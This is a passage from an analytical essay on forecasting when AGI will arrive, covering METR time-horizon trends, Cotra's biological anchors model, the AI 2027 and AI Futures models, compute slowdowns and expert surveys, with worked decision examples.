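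Later estimates for frontier AI put the improvement at about 200% a year. Researchers had already found most of the easy gains in image recognition, so progress there understated progress at the frontier, and Cotra's correction increased the error. Her concern about benchmarks was reasonable, but she couldn't tell from it how large the distortion was or whether a different error outweighed it.

#### What is easy to count

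People also tend to give too much weight to whatever they can count. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, which reached that level in 2008. But the arrival of AI also depended on how well researchers understood intelligence, and on how much computing power they would need given that understanding. Moravec could plot the growth of computing power, but had no comparable data for these other two factors.

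Cotra's forecast included a figure for better algorithms, but she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. That figure turned out to be the source of her largest error. An organisation can guard against this by listing what the date depends on before looking for data, then spending time on each item in proportion to its importance.

#### Errors that several measures share

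Several weak measures can together be strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose an organisation starts with even odds, and three indicators that are each right 55% of the time all read "early". If their errors are independent, the chance of "early" is about 65%, which is enough to make the quick plan better. But if all three use the same models and the same kinds of task, they may share the same errors. If they always do, the chance of "early" is only 55%, so the slow plan is still worth 45, and an organisation that switches to the quick plan loses 5.

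The measures that Epoch AI used to test for acceleration overlap in this way. The parts of a single forecast can also err in the same direction. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra made several smaller errors as well as the large one about algorithms, and they all happened to push her forecast date later. Yudkowsky objected to her report partly because it combined several estimates that he thought shared one mistaken assumption, which combining them would not correct.

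#### Effects of publishing

Good's theorem is about a reasoner whose evidence affects nobody else, but a published measure may change what AI developers do. Suppose that publishing the indicator that is right 70% of the time makes rival companies hurry, which raises the chance of early AGI from 50% to 60%. Following the indicator is then worth 49.6, slightly less than the 50 the organisation would have had without it.

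Nobody has measured this effect for AI timelines, but some people and companies act as if it were real. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not draw attention to a technique he considered promising because he did not want to bring AGI closer. Anthropic said that some of the details it removed from METR's assessment could help other developers go faster.

Publication can also damage trust. The *AI 2027* team shared a graph of rising time horizons that others took to be the scenario's forecast. The critic titotal found that no version of the team's timeline model had produced it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team, agreed that the graph did not represent the model well and apologised, and the team paid titotal $500 for pointing out this and other mistakes. The team responded well, but many people who saw the graph will never see the correction, and some who do may start to doubt the team's sounder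 work.

#### The cost of measuring

Measuring AI progress takes time and money. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Readers of the report got that evidence for free, but an organisation that commissions its own study has to subtract the cost from the value of what it learns.

An organisation can lose more by waiting for the results than it spends on the study. If a delay reduces the value of both plans by 10%, following the indicator that is right 70% of the time is worth 49.5 instead of 55. The organisation would then do slightly better by choosing the slow plan immediately.

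### Whether a flawed model can set limits

Cotra's model is also the subject of a dispute about whether people can learn anything from a bad forecasting model. It estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much they might need. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary of the debate, reports the model's estimates as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

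In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most criticisms of the biological anchors model. The model assumes that developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks they almost certainly won't. It also treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, and leaves out breakthroughs that could bring the date forward and shortages of training data that could push it back. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature.

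He still thinks the model can limit which probabilities are reasonable. He argued that by 2060 developers should be able to afford almost any training run that anyone now thinks necessary, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Someone who gives transformative AI less than a 25% chance by then has to explain what would still prevent it.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found defensible |
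|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method, arguing that the amount of computation in a brain is no better a guide to how much computation the first AGI will need than the brain's 20 watts are to how much electricity it will use. In his essay, which is an imaginary dialogue, Open Philanthropy suggests that the model at least gives a rough upper limit on the computing power required. He answers that this assumes the developers' way of building AI would work at all if they scaled it up, and he suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving a little beyond GPT-3's level.

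The imaginary Open Philanthropy then points out that Yudkowsky has been inconsistent, because he dismissed the estimate as irrelevant but also called it predictably too late, which would make it informative. He concedes some of this and now says that we can learn "very little" from the method about when AGI will arrive, and that, separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect earlier dates.

People who use the model to set limits reply that the first AGI doesn't have to be built as the model assumes. If methods fairly close to current ones would work with enough computing power, developers will either reach AGI that way or get there sooner with a method that needs less computing power. They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about whether such methods would work.

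On that point the evidence has so far favoured Cotra. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has mostly continued to follow computing power, without the change of approach that Yudkowsky expected. Models have also gone far beyond GPT-3, but this is not a clean test of his prediction because developers now use training methods that he was not describing. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI earlier than Cotra's model predicted. Many forecasters now think the model's median is about twenty years too late, and it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now commonly expect.

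The model supports Karnofsky's lower limits on the probability of AGI better than his upper limits. If it gives an upper limit on the computing power that AGI requires, it supports a minimum probability of AGI by the date when developers can afford that much. It can't support a maximum probability, because AGI might need far less. Karnofsky instead capped the probability for 2036 at 50% because he judged that too many uncertain things would have to go right in 15 years.

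The minimum probabilities were enough for the question Karnofsky cared about most, which was how seriously to take the possibility of transformative AI this century. They would have been less help with the running example. Suppose a funder at the time had to choose between the slow and quick plans, and 2036 divided "early" from "late". Karnofsky's range put the chance of "late" between 50% and 90%. The whole range was above the break-even point, so the funder would have chosen the slow plan, but that choice would have depended entirely on the cap, the part the model did not support.

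### Whether to act on a flawed model

The dispute over *AI 2027* is more practical, because some people have changed their lives partly in response to the scenario. Its timeline model predicted when AI would outperform the best human programmers. titotal argues that a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither.

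titotal drew six curves through METR's time horizons, each with a plausible story behind it, to show how little one could conclude from the data. Depending on the curve, superhuman programmers would arrive in less than a year, in about ten years or never. titotal doesn't endorse any of the curves or consider them equally likely, but concludes that people should prefer plans that can withstand extreme uncertainty and avoid anything that would be disastrous if their forecast were badly wrong.

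Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in a comment below titotal's essay. He acknowledged several mistakes but still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility, with a chance of about 25–40% in his updated models. He called the forecast the "least bad" one available and said that publishing it had allowed people such as titotal to find its faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response to the exchange, also describes the criticism as valuable, but says titotal goes too far in places by demanding that every curve closely match past data.

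Other defenders point out that people who reject the model still rely on some unstated assumption, such as that it is usually right to stay in one's present job. These defenders also think many decisions people have made because of short timelines are sensible precautions. A talented student who leaves university to work at an AI safety organisation may regret it if AGI is decades away, but she won't have ruined her life.

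The best available model can still be too poor to use. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much weaker in countries with very high public debt. Politicians cited the finding to support austerity, and critics later found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. Some of those politicians might have made better decisions with no number and only a general sense that the evidence was mixed.

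titotal's advice about robust plans is sensible when a mistake could be ruinous, as with Anthropic's purchases of computing capacity. In other cases, robustness can be expensive. The quick plan in the running example is robust, because it is worth 40 whenever AGI arrives. If the chance of "late" is 80%, choosing it means giving up a slow plan worth 80. An organisation can decide whether that is too high a price only if it has some idea of the probability, so titotal's advice does not remove the need for an estimate.

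The defenders' argument has a similar gap, because a published model isn't necessarily better than the unstated assumption it replaces. An organisation that assumes even odds and uses no indicator does better than one that follows an indicator it has badly overrated. The *AI 2027* model is a reasonable basis for taking early dates seriously and for precautions that are easy to reverse, but titotal's criticisms are strong enough that nobody should base a major, irreversible decision on that model alone.

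### Imprecise probabilities

A forecaster who can't defend a single number may prefer to give a range. Suppose she can find no good reason to put the median date 40 years away rather than 50. Some philosophers and forecasters argue that she should then keep every value in between, because picking one would overstate how much she knows. She can still reject values she has good reason to think wrong.

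If the range spans the break-even point, the organisation needs another rule to choose a plan. Suppose the chance of "late" is somewhere between 30% and 60%. The slow plan could be worth as little as 30, so an organisation that wants the best worst case would choose the quick plan. An organisation that used the middle of the range, 45%, would choose the slow plan. Both accept the same range, so they disagree about how to handle uncertainty rather than about AI, and the range doesn't settle which of them is right.

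With imprecise probabilities, free evidence can make a reasoner worse off by her own standards. Suppose she starts with exactly even odds and consults an indicator whose reliability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Whatever it shows, her probability for "late" widens from 50% to a range of 20% to 80%, which philosophers call "dilation". If she goes by the worst case, the slow plan is now worth only 20, so she switches to the quick plan, which is worth 40. Had she not looked, she would have kept the slow plan, which was worth 50. This is a serious objection to combining ranges with a worst-case rule, but not to using ranges to describe uncertainty.

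Choosing a range also takes judgement. A forecaster who can't explain why the probability should be 45% rather than 50% will probably also struggle to explain why the range should start at 30% rather than 25%. But she can at least check whether moving the ends of the range by a few points would change the decision.

### A short test for a measure

Before using a measure, an organisation can work through five questions.

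1. Could any plausible result change the decision?
2. Would the measure still be worth following at the lowest reliability that seems plausible?
3. Does anyone have a reason to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure?
4. How much does it overlap with evidence that the organisation has already counted?
5. Is it worth the cost, including any delay and any effect of publishing it?

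FrontierMath now fails on the first question, because leading models would score close to 100% whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is more promising. Anyone can read it for free, and METR has no obvious reason to inflate it, though developers have a reason to raise the benchmark scores behind it. But the estimate overlaps heavily with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an organisation that has already counted a recent rise in that index should give the estimate less weight.

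To answer the second question, the organisation can estimate how likely it would be to see such a doubling if AGI were coming early, and how likely if it were coming late. If it started with even odds, the quick plan is better only if the doubling is more than one and a half times as likely in the early case. Probabilities of 70% in the early case and 40% in the late case would be enough. If it started with an 80% chance of "late", the doubling would have to be more than six times as likely in the early case, which is hard to defend for an estimate that METR itself thinks could plausibly be as low as 1.3.

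## Estimating a date from trends and models

The simplest way to turn a measure into a date is to assume that its recent trend will continue. This takes a current level, a growth rate and a threshold, which is the level at which the forecaster expects the event to happen. For a quantity that keeps doubling,

date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. If a model's time horizon is two hours and the threshold is sixteen hours, three doublings remain, which would take a year and a half at six months each.

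### A worked extrapolation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 14 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, and ten working years are 10.7 doublings away. METR's January 2026 data gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins, and each leads to different dates.

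| Doubling time | One working month | One working year | Ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | January 2030 | November 2031 |

These dates illustrate the method and are not forecasts. METR calculated the doubling times before it corrected a measurement mistake in March (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

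An error in the estimate of the current level moves the forecast date by a limited amount. If the model's true horizon was 24 hours instead of 12, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. The actual uncertainty was larger. The journalist Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach one month at the end of November 2027 starting from the bottom of that interval, and at the end of July 2026 starting from the top. A thirteenfold uncertainty about the level therefore moves the date by 16 months.

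An error in the growth rate shifts the estimated date more when the threshold is further away. Replacing the fastest rate with the slowest delays the one-month horizon by about 13 months, the one-year horizon by 26 months and the ten-year horizon by 38 months. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their time on the growth rate and the threshold, even though the latest model's score gets most of the attention.

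#### Choosing the threshold

No measurement shows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. Some forecasters assume that AI could take over AI research once it can complete projects that take people roughly a year. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox suggests that a year might be enough because people can perhaps split even very complex problems into year-long pieces. An AI that could do any one-year task in a field might therefore be able to do everything in that field.

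Critics reply that an AI could complete a year-long task that is as clearly specified as METR's and still be unable to decide which research is worth doing. They consider a one-year horizon necessary for automating research but not sufficient.

Even the definition of a month can change the estimated date. Fox also started from 12 hours and used a doubling time of about seven months, but he expected month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks in 2031, roughly a year later than the bottom row of the table. His dates fit the formula if a month means all 730 of its hours instead of the 167 that a person works, which adds about two doublings.

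The technology writer Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend describes the wrong kind of work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes real tasks in-house. Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

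Some gap is unsurprising, because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and a specialist who knew it well might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so with a doubling time of 131 days it would delay reaching a threshold by just under two years.

That is true only if AI improves as fast at real work as on the benchmark, and Naam finds that it doesn't. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some progress. But if the slower rate is typical, dates based on METR's trend are too early by an amount that keeps growing.

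#### The November measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on 20 November, using longer tasks and newer models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement.

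The earlier extrapolation can be checked roughly against the update. Starting from 12 hours in February, the three doubling times would have put a 40-hour horizon in July 2026, September 2026 and January 2027. The horizon had reached 40 hours by November, so the slowest trend was too slow, though the comparison is inexact because METR has changed its tasks. Extrapolating from 40 hours in November with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a one-month horizon in July 2027 and a one-year horizon in July 2028, both within two months of the table's middle row.

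### Curves that bend upwards

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. METR uses this exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR has also seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would imply. But it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Past data could therefore fit an exponential well even if a slowdown was coming.

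The original timeline model behind *AI 2027* included the opposite possibility, that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a probability of 45%, before counting any help that AI gives to AI research. If the first doubling takes time *D* and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*).

When *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds *D* ÷ (1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and the first doubling takes 131 days.

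| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | September 2028 | Never |
| 5% less time | May 2028 | April 2033 |
| 10% less time | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 15% less time | October 2027 | June 2028 |

The dates for a one-year horizon differ by less than a year, but the dates for an infinite horizon range from 2028 to never. Measurements on tasks of up to a few days or weeks can't distinguish a 5% speed-up from a 10% one, because the curves are still close together and each measurement is uncertain by a factor of several. The forecaster has to choose the speed-up by judgement, and that choice determines the forecast dates for the most advanced milestones.

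The core of titotal's technical criticism was that the *AI 2027* team had no data to support accelerating growth and had picked the shape of the curve arbitrarily. Lifland accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible than the team's own. He defended accelerating growth by arguing that going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require new abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. Someone who can already carry out a hundred-year project probably needs to learn much less to manage a thousand-year one. Because this argument is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, some versions of the model delayed the acceleration until time horizons had grown.

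The argument makes it reasonable to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when acceleration will start or the value of *r*. Lifland said that forecasters who are very confident that growth won't accelerate this way should think superhuman programmers are much less likely by the end of 2027, but should still put the chance above 10% if they agree with the rest of the model.

titotal also criticised a second part of the model, based on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The team had fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and then replaced its result with a personal forecast. Lifland replied that forecasters should be free to adjust a fit when they know something the data don't show. One curve levelled off at a score of 0.5, for example, although people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. He did agree that the RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time-horizon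 part of the model, and that the team should perhaps drop them.

Other readers complained that the model had so many adjustable numbers that it could reproduce whatever its makers already believed. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. He thought any forecast of AGI had to rely on intuitive estimates, because there is no data on several of the most important factors. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but it makes the result the team's judgement worked out in detail, which deserves less weight than a measured trend.

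### Biological anchors

A different approach is to forecast the inputs to AI. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model. It has the same three parts as a trend extrapolation, with computing power in place of task length.

Cotra estimated the threshold using several comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (some 30 years), or 10²⁴ operations in total. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. For other estimates in between, Cotra assumed an AI that does about as much computation per second as a brain and calculated how much training it would need. Cotra then gave each comparison a weight, which produced a probability distribution over thresholds.

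She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, based on the price of computing, how much they would be willing to spend, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was roughly the probability that developers could afford the threshold amount of computation by then.

Her best guess in 2020 was a median of about 2050, with an 18% chance by 2036. She thought medians from 2040 to 2090 were defensible, as were probabilities of about 2% to 45% by 2036. The wide range is unsurprising, since the highest threshold was a hundred thousand trillion times the lowest.

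In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now had in mind a more specific and somewhat lower standard for transformative AI.

The model's largest error was in how fast algorithms would improve, and it shows how much a growth rate matters. At Cotra's 30% a year, a given amount of computation achieves about 14 times as much after ten years, compared with 59,000 times as much at the later estimate of about 200% a year. That difference of more than three and a half orders of magnitude matters as much as a large disagreement about the brain.

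### The AI Futures Model

Cotra's projections did not include AI speeding up its own development. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model centred on that effect, replacing the ones behind *AI 2027*. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

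The model's basic quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the gains from better software. If a company doubles its computing power and finds methods that make each unit three times as useful, its effective compute grows sixfold. The model assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026 the team set the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

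The team then estimates the model's threshold, which is how much effective compute an automated coder would need. At first the team chose a time horizon and worked out how much effective compute would produce it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that this was unsatisfactory because nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would bend upwards.

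The model includes a feedback loop through coding. At each level of effective compute, it adds up the coding work that human engineers and AI can do together. More coding work speeds up research, better research raises effective compute, and higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding. Once AI can do all of it, the model tracks the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Growth in staff and computing power also affects the pace throughout.

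Small details of this loop can shift the dates. An earlier version of the model assumed that people would achieve today's rate of progress without AI. As AI began to contribute noticeably, this assumption made the model underestimate the effective compute behind recent trends, so its forecasts were too early. The team corrected this in August. The team also began to simulate the training of each new model, because a better training method helps little until a company has trained a model with it. That change lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast rise from automated coding to superintelligence.

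#### Extrapolating uplift

The August version added coding uplift as another way to set the threshold. An uplift of 1 means AI has no effect, so the team extrapolates uplift minus one, which is the extra speed AI provides. Going from an uplift of 1.5 to 2 doubles that extra speed, from 0.5 to 1.

Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one of his numbers at a time moves the date as follows.

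| Change | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at the threshold instead of 20 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is a compromise. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one had doubled about every two months. But the later survey followed an unusually strong model, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

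The alternative values for current uplift also have support. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated the effect. Because the method uses uplift minus one, it magnifies the relative differences between these values. An uplift of 2 is less than twice an uplift of 1.2 but means five times as much extra speed.

The main advantage of uplift is a clearer threshold. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 32 delays the estimated date by only about four months, whereas raising a time-horizon threshold from one month to one year delays it by ten months to nearly two years. The disadvantage is that uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon, so its level is very uncertain.

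#### Extrapolating revenue

The team also added revenue to its forecast. It assumes that the leading AI company's annual revenue grows exponentially with the ECI, and guesses how much that company would earn when it first had an automated coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Because the forecast depends on capability rather than the date, forecast revenue grows more slowly if data-centre construction slows and faster if AI accelerates research.

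At 15 points a year, the past relationship implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The team expects this to slow soon and uses five- to sevenfold growth for the present. The model omits two other factors that affect revenue, the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on each request.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo very similar dates for an automated coder, even though he had chosen the inputs before calculating the results. He took this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because he supplied all the inputs and all three methods use the same underlying model. The team acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously inclined to confirm its existing views.

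Estimating a date still requires considerable judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, gives each author's overall view of when an automated coder would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
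| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built and used the same model had medians more than two years apart, and their late dates differed by four decades. Lifland set his forecast later than the model's because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model's forecast and thought the later date had proved more accurate. Halstead found the model overconfident. He put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%, and at 80% by January 2035, compared with the model's nearly 90%.

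### The extrapolations of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%. The report led the team to try several simpler methods alongside the full model, using each to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

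| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
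| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI can improve its own software very quickly without more computing power | During 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about a year and a half. Most of the trend extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the last one relies on what staff say about their own productivity, so its date could be too early.

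The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. The team got it by discarding every simulated history from the existing model that didn't include a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining histories were very unlikely under the model and tended to have unusually fast feedback. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the remaining histories.

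Filtering works well if the model is right and only some of the team's inputs were wrong, but if the model is wrong, the surviving histories may have matched the November figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

The methods' agreement is also weaker than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on evidence from one company. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's plausible range, AI would be adding only about a third of the extra speed the team assumed. Zvi accepts that AI is likely to advance much faster in 2027, but warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

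Economists disagree about the cause as well. Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though a company also spends on experiments, data and staff. An acceleration caused by AI should strengthen as AI improves, whereas one caused by spending will last only as long as the company can keep increasing its budget.

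### If compute, power or money run short

Several forecasters expect progress to slow because its inputs can't keep growing at the present rate. Spending that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years, which would turn $20 billion into $1.6 trillion. Eventually a company will run out of investors, chips or electricity. On this view, growth will be unusually rapid for the next few years, and if AGI doesn't arrive in that time, it may take much longer.

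Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this would mean for METR's trend. In their model, computing power contributes to progress in two ways. Companies use some of it to train larger models and some to run the experiments through which researchers find better methods. If both uses grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast:

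future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing the small and large models in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share methods but used different amounts of computing power. After allowing for differences between the families and between the benchmarks, a single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, although correcting for how efficiently they had been trained reduced the flattening. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

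They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows after about 2028. With this slowdown, models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than on the old trend, because models take longer to reach this higher standard and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

The 2029 baseline now looks too late. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from November's level of about a week, models would reach the one-month horizon in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The recent speed also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018, but horizons have grown much faster since 2024, with no matching jump in the growth of computing power.

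One explanation is that companies have found methods that use computing power more efficiently, in which case a shortage would matter less than the theory suggests. Another is that they got a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It used to take up a small part of the computing budget, so companies could expand it much faster than the budget itself, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part. Toby Ord similarly argues that if most of the recent gains came from letting models use more computing power when they work on a problem (inference), progress should soon return to its slower pre-2024 pace.

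METR's doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this had not happened as of the models METR measured in November. A return to the old pace also wouldn't undo the gains already made. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, time horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been, which puts AI about two years ahead of the old trend.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better methods. Their model therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Model allows for one. Much of the gap between early and late forecasts comes from this disagreement, and time-horizon data can't settle it because the growth so far is consistent with both views. If a company's AI progress kept accelerating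 after its computing budget had levelled off, that would be strong evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption.

A forecaster can include a slowdown without settling the dispute. If the 131-day doubling time from the worked extrapolation becomes twice as long at the start of 2028, the one-month horizon still arrives in June 2027, but the one-year horizon moves from September 2028 to June 2029 and the ten-year horizon from December 2029 to November 2031. A funder whose plan depends on month-long tasks can ignore this possible slowdown, but it would give a funder whose plan depends on ten-year tasks nearly two more years.

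## Asking forecasters, and how accurate past forecasts have been

Every model of AI progress relies on a guess about which task length, index score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI. An organisation can instead ask people directly when they expect AGI. Many people have already answered, so judging how much to trust their forecasts is harder than collecting them.

### Surveys, panels and open platforms

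AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, as Portfolio reports. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. Some respondents estimate the probability that high-level machine intelligence will exist by certain years, and others estimate the years by which it will reach certain probabilities. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. In the latest round, the average curve reached 50% in 2042.

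AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organisers try to avoid a skewed sample. They pay respondents, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in that round reached the end, so few people can have quit because they disliked the questions.

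The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel consists of AI experts from research, industry and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute reports a separate median for each group. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, in both cases assuming it arrives before 2100.

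A panel survey asks the same people more than once, so it can show whether they have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to rate AI's impact by 2040 against that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

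On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. The site combines the forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, which keeps the figures up to date, but some questions attract very few people. In an early copy of the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the median forecast was 65.7%, from 15 forecasters. In a later copy, it was 42.4%, from 22. The best score was about 41%.

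### The effect of the question

AI Impacts gives respondents a detailed definition, which is reproduced in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The definition includes instructions to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Even so, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 56 years. The organisers assign questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from who answered them.

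One of LEAP's early questions had a different problem. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each description at that date. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a panellist who expects 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that most of them won't. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, explained the error and the institute revised its report.

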